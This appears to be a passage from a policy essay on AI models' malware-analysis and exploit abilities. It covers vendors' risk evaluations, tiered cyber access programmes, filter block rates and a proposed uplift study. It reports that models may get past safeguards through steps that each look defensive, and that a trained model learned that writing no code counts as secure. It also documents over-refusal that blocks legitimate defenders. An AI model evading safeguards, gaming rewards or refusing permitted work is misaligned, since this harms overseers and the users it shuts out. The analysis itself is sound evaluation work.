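Meta concluded that CWM posed a "moderate" risk and released it. It argued that people can already download models that are at least as good at these tasks, so releasing one more adds little risk. The scores support this argument. They are weaker evidence of what CWM could do after retraining, because Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in model development and so did not retrain CWM for attacks before testing it. Because the weights are open, one expert could retrain the model and share the result.

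### Reading in other assessments

The results for these four models are weak evidence about the strongest models of the time. Anthropic's card reports four tests of Mythos 5.1's abilities, all involving flaws in legitimate software. In one, the model turned crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. In another, it received a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and gained full control in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic still judged the model to be in Tier 1, noting that it had yet to see new kinds of attack.

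Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, which lists five such tests, adds CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multistage operations. None of the five measures malware analysis.

An outside evaluator, the UK government's AI Security Institute, comes closer to testing malware understanding. The Decoder reports that the advanced tasks among its 95 capture-the-flag tasks include reverse engineering and unpacking obfuscated malware. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.7. These averages combine reading code with exploitation and cryptography, so a model could do well overall and still be poor at unpacking malware. The institute also simulated a 32-step break-in at a company, which GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of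 10 attempts.

OpenAI and Google provide less detail about reading malware. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of its cyber access levels describes testing GPT-5.5 on long defensive tasks but gives no score for malware analysis. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's model card for the older Gemini 3 Pro gave only a brief overview and withheld the results of several tests. Outsiders can't judge how much reading malware counted in an assessment without seeing the separate results.

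### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a different idea of risk behind OpenAI's access rules, in which the danger depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. In February 2026 the company introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens restrictions for people who verify their identity. In April it began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and released GPT-5.4-Cyber to those in the highest tiers. This version of GPT-5.4 refuses less security work and can reverse-engineer binaries, so vetted users can check compiled software for malware and flaws without its source code.

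A month later, binary reverse engineering no longer required the most permissive model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals on malware analysis, binary reverse engineering and similar work. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, for jobs such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords, hide from defenders, keep access to a compromised machine, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

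OpenAI's examples show how its access levels differ. When a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in a web programming tool, the standard model declines and offers alternatives, such as a program that checks whether software is affected. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but it declines to run the exploit against a live internet address, which only GPT-5.5-Cyber helps with.

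For vetted defenders, OpenAI's rules depend on whether the target is a practice server or someone's live system, not on whether the model explains an attack or builds one.

The most permissive access level has since gained more capable models. OpenAI designed the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, but Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that a June update also improved its abilities. GPT-6 Cyber existed by November, and a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes it as able to find and exploit security flaws.

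### Anthropic's categories

When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1, it published a detailed four-category list of what its filters should block.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing, improving, modifying or debugging malware; obfuscation and packing | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; authorised attacks to test defences | Block until better controls exist on who is asking |
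| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
| Benign | Malware reverse engineering; responding to incidents | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic's rules treat reading disguised malware as benign and prohibit disguising it. But its filters leave what it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. An analyst's questions about ransomware, stolen data and evasion may easily be blocked.

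Defensive and offensive work are harder to tell apart when the code is compiled. Anthropic lets users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in binaries, because it considers searching binaries more often the work of attackers. Malware analysts also start with a binary. Both tasks begin with decompiling it and working out what its functions do, so a filter may have to classify a request before the user has stated a purpose.

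### Three tiers and 50 trials

In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its access programme into three tiers. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's page for applicants.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
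| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Malware analysis is both on the benign list and in the first restricted tier. The safety margin probably explains this, since Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes the programme as having fewer automated blocks on such work. Extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden in every tier.

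Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, with five attempts at each of 10 challenges.

| Access | Trials the safeguards blocked | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a success rate of 67.6 per cent with no safeguards. The rate was about the same under Red Team Access but fell to 8 per cent under Defense Access. This is good evidence that Anthropic can offer malware analysis to more people without giving most of them a model that will carry out a whole attack.

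Every task in the test was an attack, so the result doesn't show whether the Defense Access tier separates analysis from attack. A filter that blocked everything would have scored even higher, just as a detector that flags every file has perfect recall. To find out, Anthropic would have to run malware-analysis tasks under the same settings and report how many the filter blocked.

In the four successful trials, the filters may have missed something, or the model may have reached its goal by steps that each looked like defensive work. With only 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 19 per cent, and the estimate is even less certain because the trials repeated the same 10 challenges. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance, somebody who tried ten times would succeed at least once 57 per cent of the time. But they would also leave a record of blocked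 attempts under a verified identity. Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and the protection depends partly on somebody noticing those blocked attempts.

### Explaining code and supplying a tool

Developers can also train a model to decide which help to give. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model to reason about written safety rules before answering. The rules forbid insecure code and actionable suggestions for malicious activity, but allow explanations of security concepts.

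The second model that judged the answers still had instructions to reject any explanation that would facilitate an attack, as well as malicious code. The general idea that ransomware encrypts files and withholds the key is clearly a concept. An attacker might be able to act on a complete account of how one sample disables a particular security product, but that account is also what an analyst at the company that makes the product most needs.

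Liu and colleagues had to stop their model from refusing too much. In tasks that called for secure code, it learned that writing no code always counted as secure, so they gave refusals only 0.8 of the full reward. They also mixed in basic security questions and counted every answer that wasn't appropriate as over-refusal. The training made their final model refuse fewer harmless requests. But basic questions test textbook knowledge, and a model that answers them all might still refuse to explain a real malware sample.

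Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that tests of refusal should separate requests for working malicious code from requests for security knowledge. A single refusal rate can hide the difference. Suppose that a test contains 80 requests for malicious code and 20 for knowledge:

- One model refuses all 80 requests for code and answers all 20 questions.
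- Another refuses 60 requests for code and all 20 questions.

Both have a refusal rate of 80 per cent, although the second supplies malicious code 20 times and explains nothing.

To build a cleaner test, Young and Moody took 3,133 requests from four public benchmarks and had five models from different companies label each one as asking for code or for knowledge, then used the majority label. All five models agreed on 69.3 per cent of the requests, and overall agreement was 0.876 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final set has 1,554 requests for code and, for comparison, 388 for knowledge.

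Such high agreement shows that the form of a request is usually easy to recognise. Almost anyone can tell "write a keylogger" (a program that records what people type) from "explain how a keylogger works". But the labels don't measure how much harm an answer would do. The hard cases for malware analysis fall between these two kinds of request, when the user already has malicious code and wants the model to do something with it.

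Some evidence suggests that models have been less careful with requests that start from existing code, such as completing or translating it. In RMCBench, one of the four sources Young and Moody use, 11 older models refused 28.71 per cent of all requests but only 11.52 per cent of these. Turning decompiled malware into readable source code is also a kind of translation. When Intezer's agents rebuilt the TinyTurla-NG backdoor, they produced code that is useful for analysis but that anyone who has it could compile into a backdoor. Under Anthropic's categories, that work could count as either benign reverse engineering or prohibited malware development. A more workable rule might allow explanations of individual functions for everyone and limit complete, working reconstructions to vetted users.

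### What refusals cost defenders

Caution can also block a lot of safe work, as Saebo and colleagues' results showed. The filters have improved since the summer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing of Claude Fable 5.2 in November produced about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. If this is right, many of the earlier blocks did not prevent any harm.

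When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8, which has filters of its own, answers it instead. That may be enough for a short script, but less so for a large, protected binary, on which the strongest models have been far ahead. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Cursor had become almost unusable because most prompts were blocked. The developer could not find a way to apply for an exemption through Cursor. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates how a defender can be eligible for access and still not get it.

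Anthropic acknowledged the same problem in the July version of its rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, where it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Under the October rules, a security firm that analyses malware for clients needs a second approval for that work, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers question the model directly. A team whose samples arrive with a client's private files may also find it difficult to let Anthropic keep the data.

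Losing a model altogether is worse. In June 2026, US government restrictions cut off access to some of Anthropic's models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives protested that the restrictions had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories had an interest in getting the models back, and were mainly concerned with finding flaws in their own software. But malware analysts who relied on those models would have lost them too.

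### The limit that open weights set

Identity checks and filters work only when a company runs the model on its own servers. Anyone can download CWM and run it privately, and nobody can recall the copies. For an open-weight model, the risk assessment before release is therefore the developer's last point of control, which makes Meta's decision not to test malicious retraining more important.

How much this weakens the access rules depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. On SRE-Bench's difficult binaries they were far behind in 2026, so restricting the best closed models still denies some help to attackers who need to understand large or protected programs. It denies much less to attackers who have readable source code, because open-weight models can already write exploits for many flaws when given a description of them.

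Euronews' *Anthropic expands access to Mythos despite warnings of mass cyberattacks* reports Anthropic's estimate that more companies would have models as powerful as Mythos within a year and could release them without safeguards. If open-weight models become equally good at reading malware, restrictions on using models to read it will mostly affect people who follow the rules.

### What a reading test would need

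No current assessment shows whether a model's skill at reading malware makes misuse more likely. A high score on an existing reading test wouldn't show this either, but the strengths and gaps of those tests suggest what a better test would include.

Assessments should pair every malicious sample with a similar harmless program. For example, a backup tool and a safe imitation of ransomware could differ only in where the encryption key goes. The model would get credit for a pair only if it judged both programs correctly. A model that called everything malicious would score zero, and one that guessed at random between two verdicts would score 25 per cent on average. Running the pairs with the filters switched on would also show how often the filters stop people from analysing harmless software.

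The programs should be new and private, like those in SRE-Bench, but there should be many more unrelated ones.

Models also need the tools that analysts use, including a decompiler and a sandbox, or the test will underestimate them, as Meta's may have. Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Some of gpt-oss-120b's failures on Cybench may have been a kind of refusal, because it gave general advice instead of attempting the task. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable when measuring a model's usefulness to an attacker who can see when something works, but success on the first attempt is a better measure of its usefulness to an analyst, who often can't tell whether an answer is right.

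Uplift is a comparison, so measuring it requires a human baseline. The test should include people of different skill levels, because a model may help novices but not experts, as Basque and colleagues found. Participants should work with the free tools and published reports they would have anyway.

The remaining part is a building task on the same programs, in which people adapt the harmless imitations in a contained environment, with or without an accurate explanation. The difference between the two groups' success rates would measure what the explanation contributed:

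Contribution of the explanation = success rate with it − success rate without it

Such a study would have to be much larger than Basque and colleagues' experiment. If 55 of 100 people succeeded with the explanation and 40 of 100 succeeded without it, the estimated effect of the explanation would be 15 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 29.

The evaluators should publish only overall success rates for the building task. Attackers might be able to reuse the solutions as tools, and a breakdown by technique would show them what the model is best at building. Withholding these details makes the results harder to check, so an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute could hold them and confirm the overall rates.

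A result like this could support different access rules for reading malware and for building it. If explanations clearly helped people adapt the programs, a developer would have a reason to restrict the most detailed explanations to vetted users. A model's high score on reading malware would be a poor reason to keep malware analysis from the public if a large study found that explanations made little or no difference.
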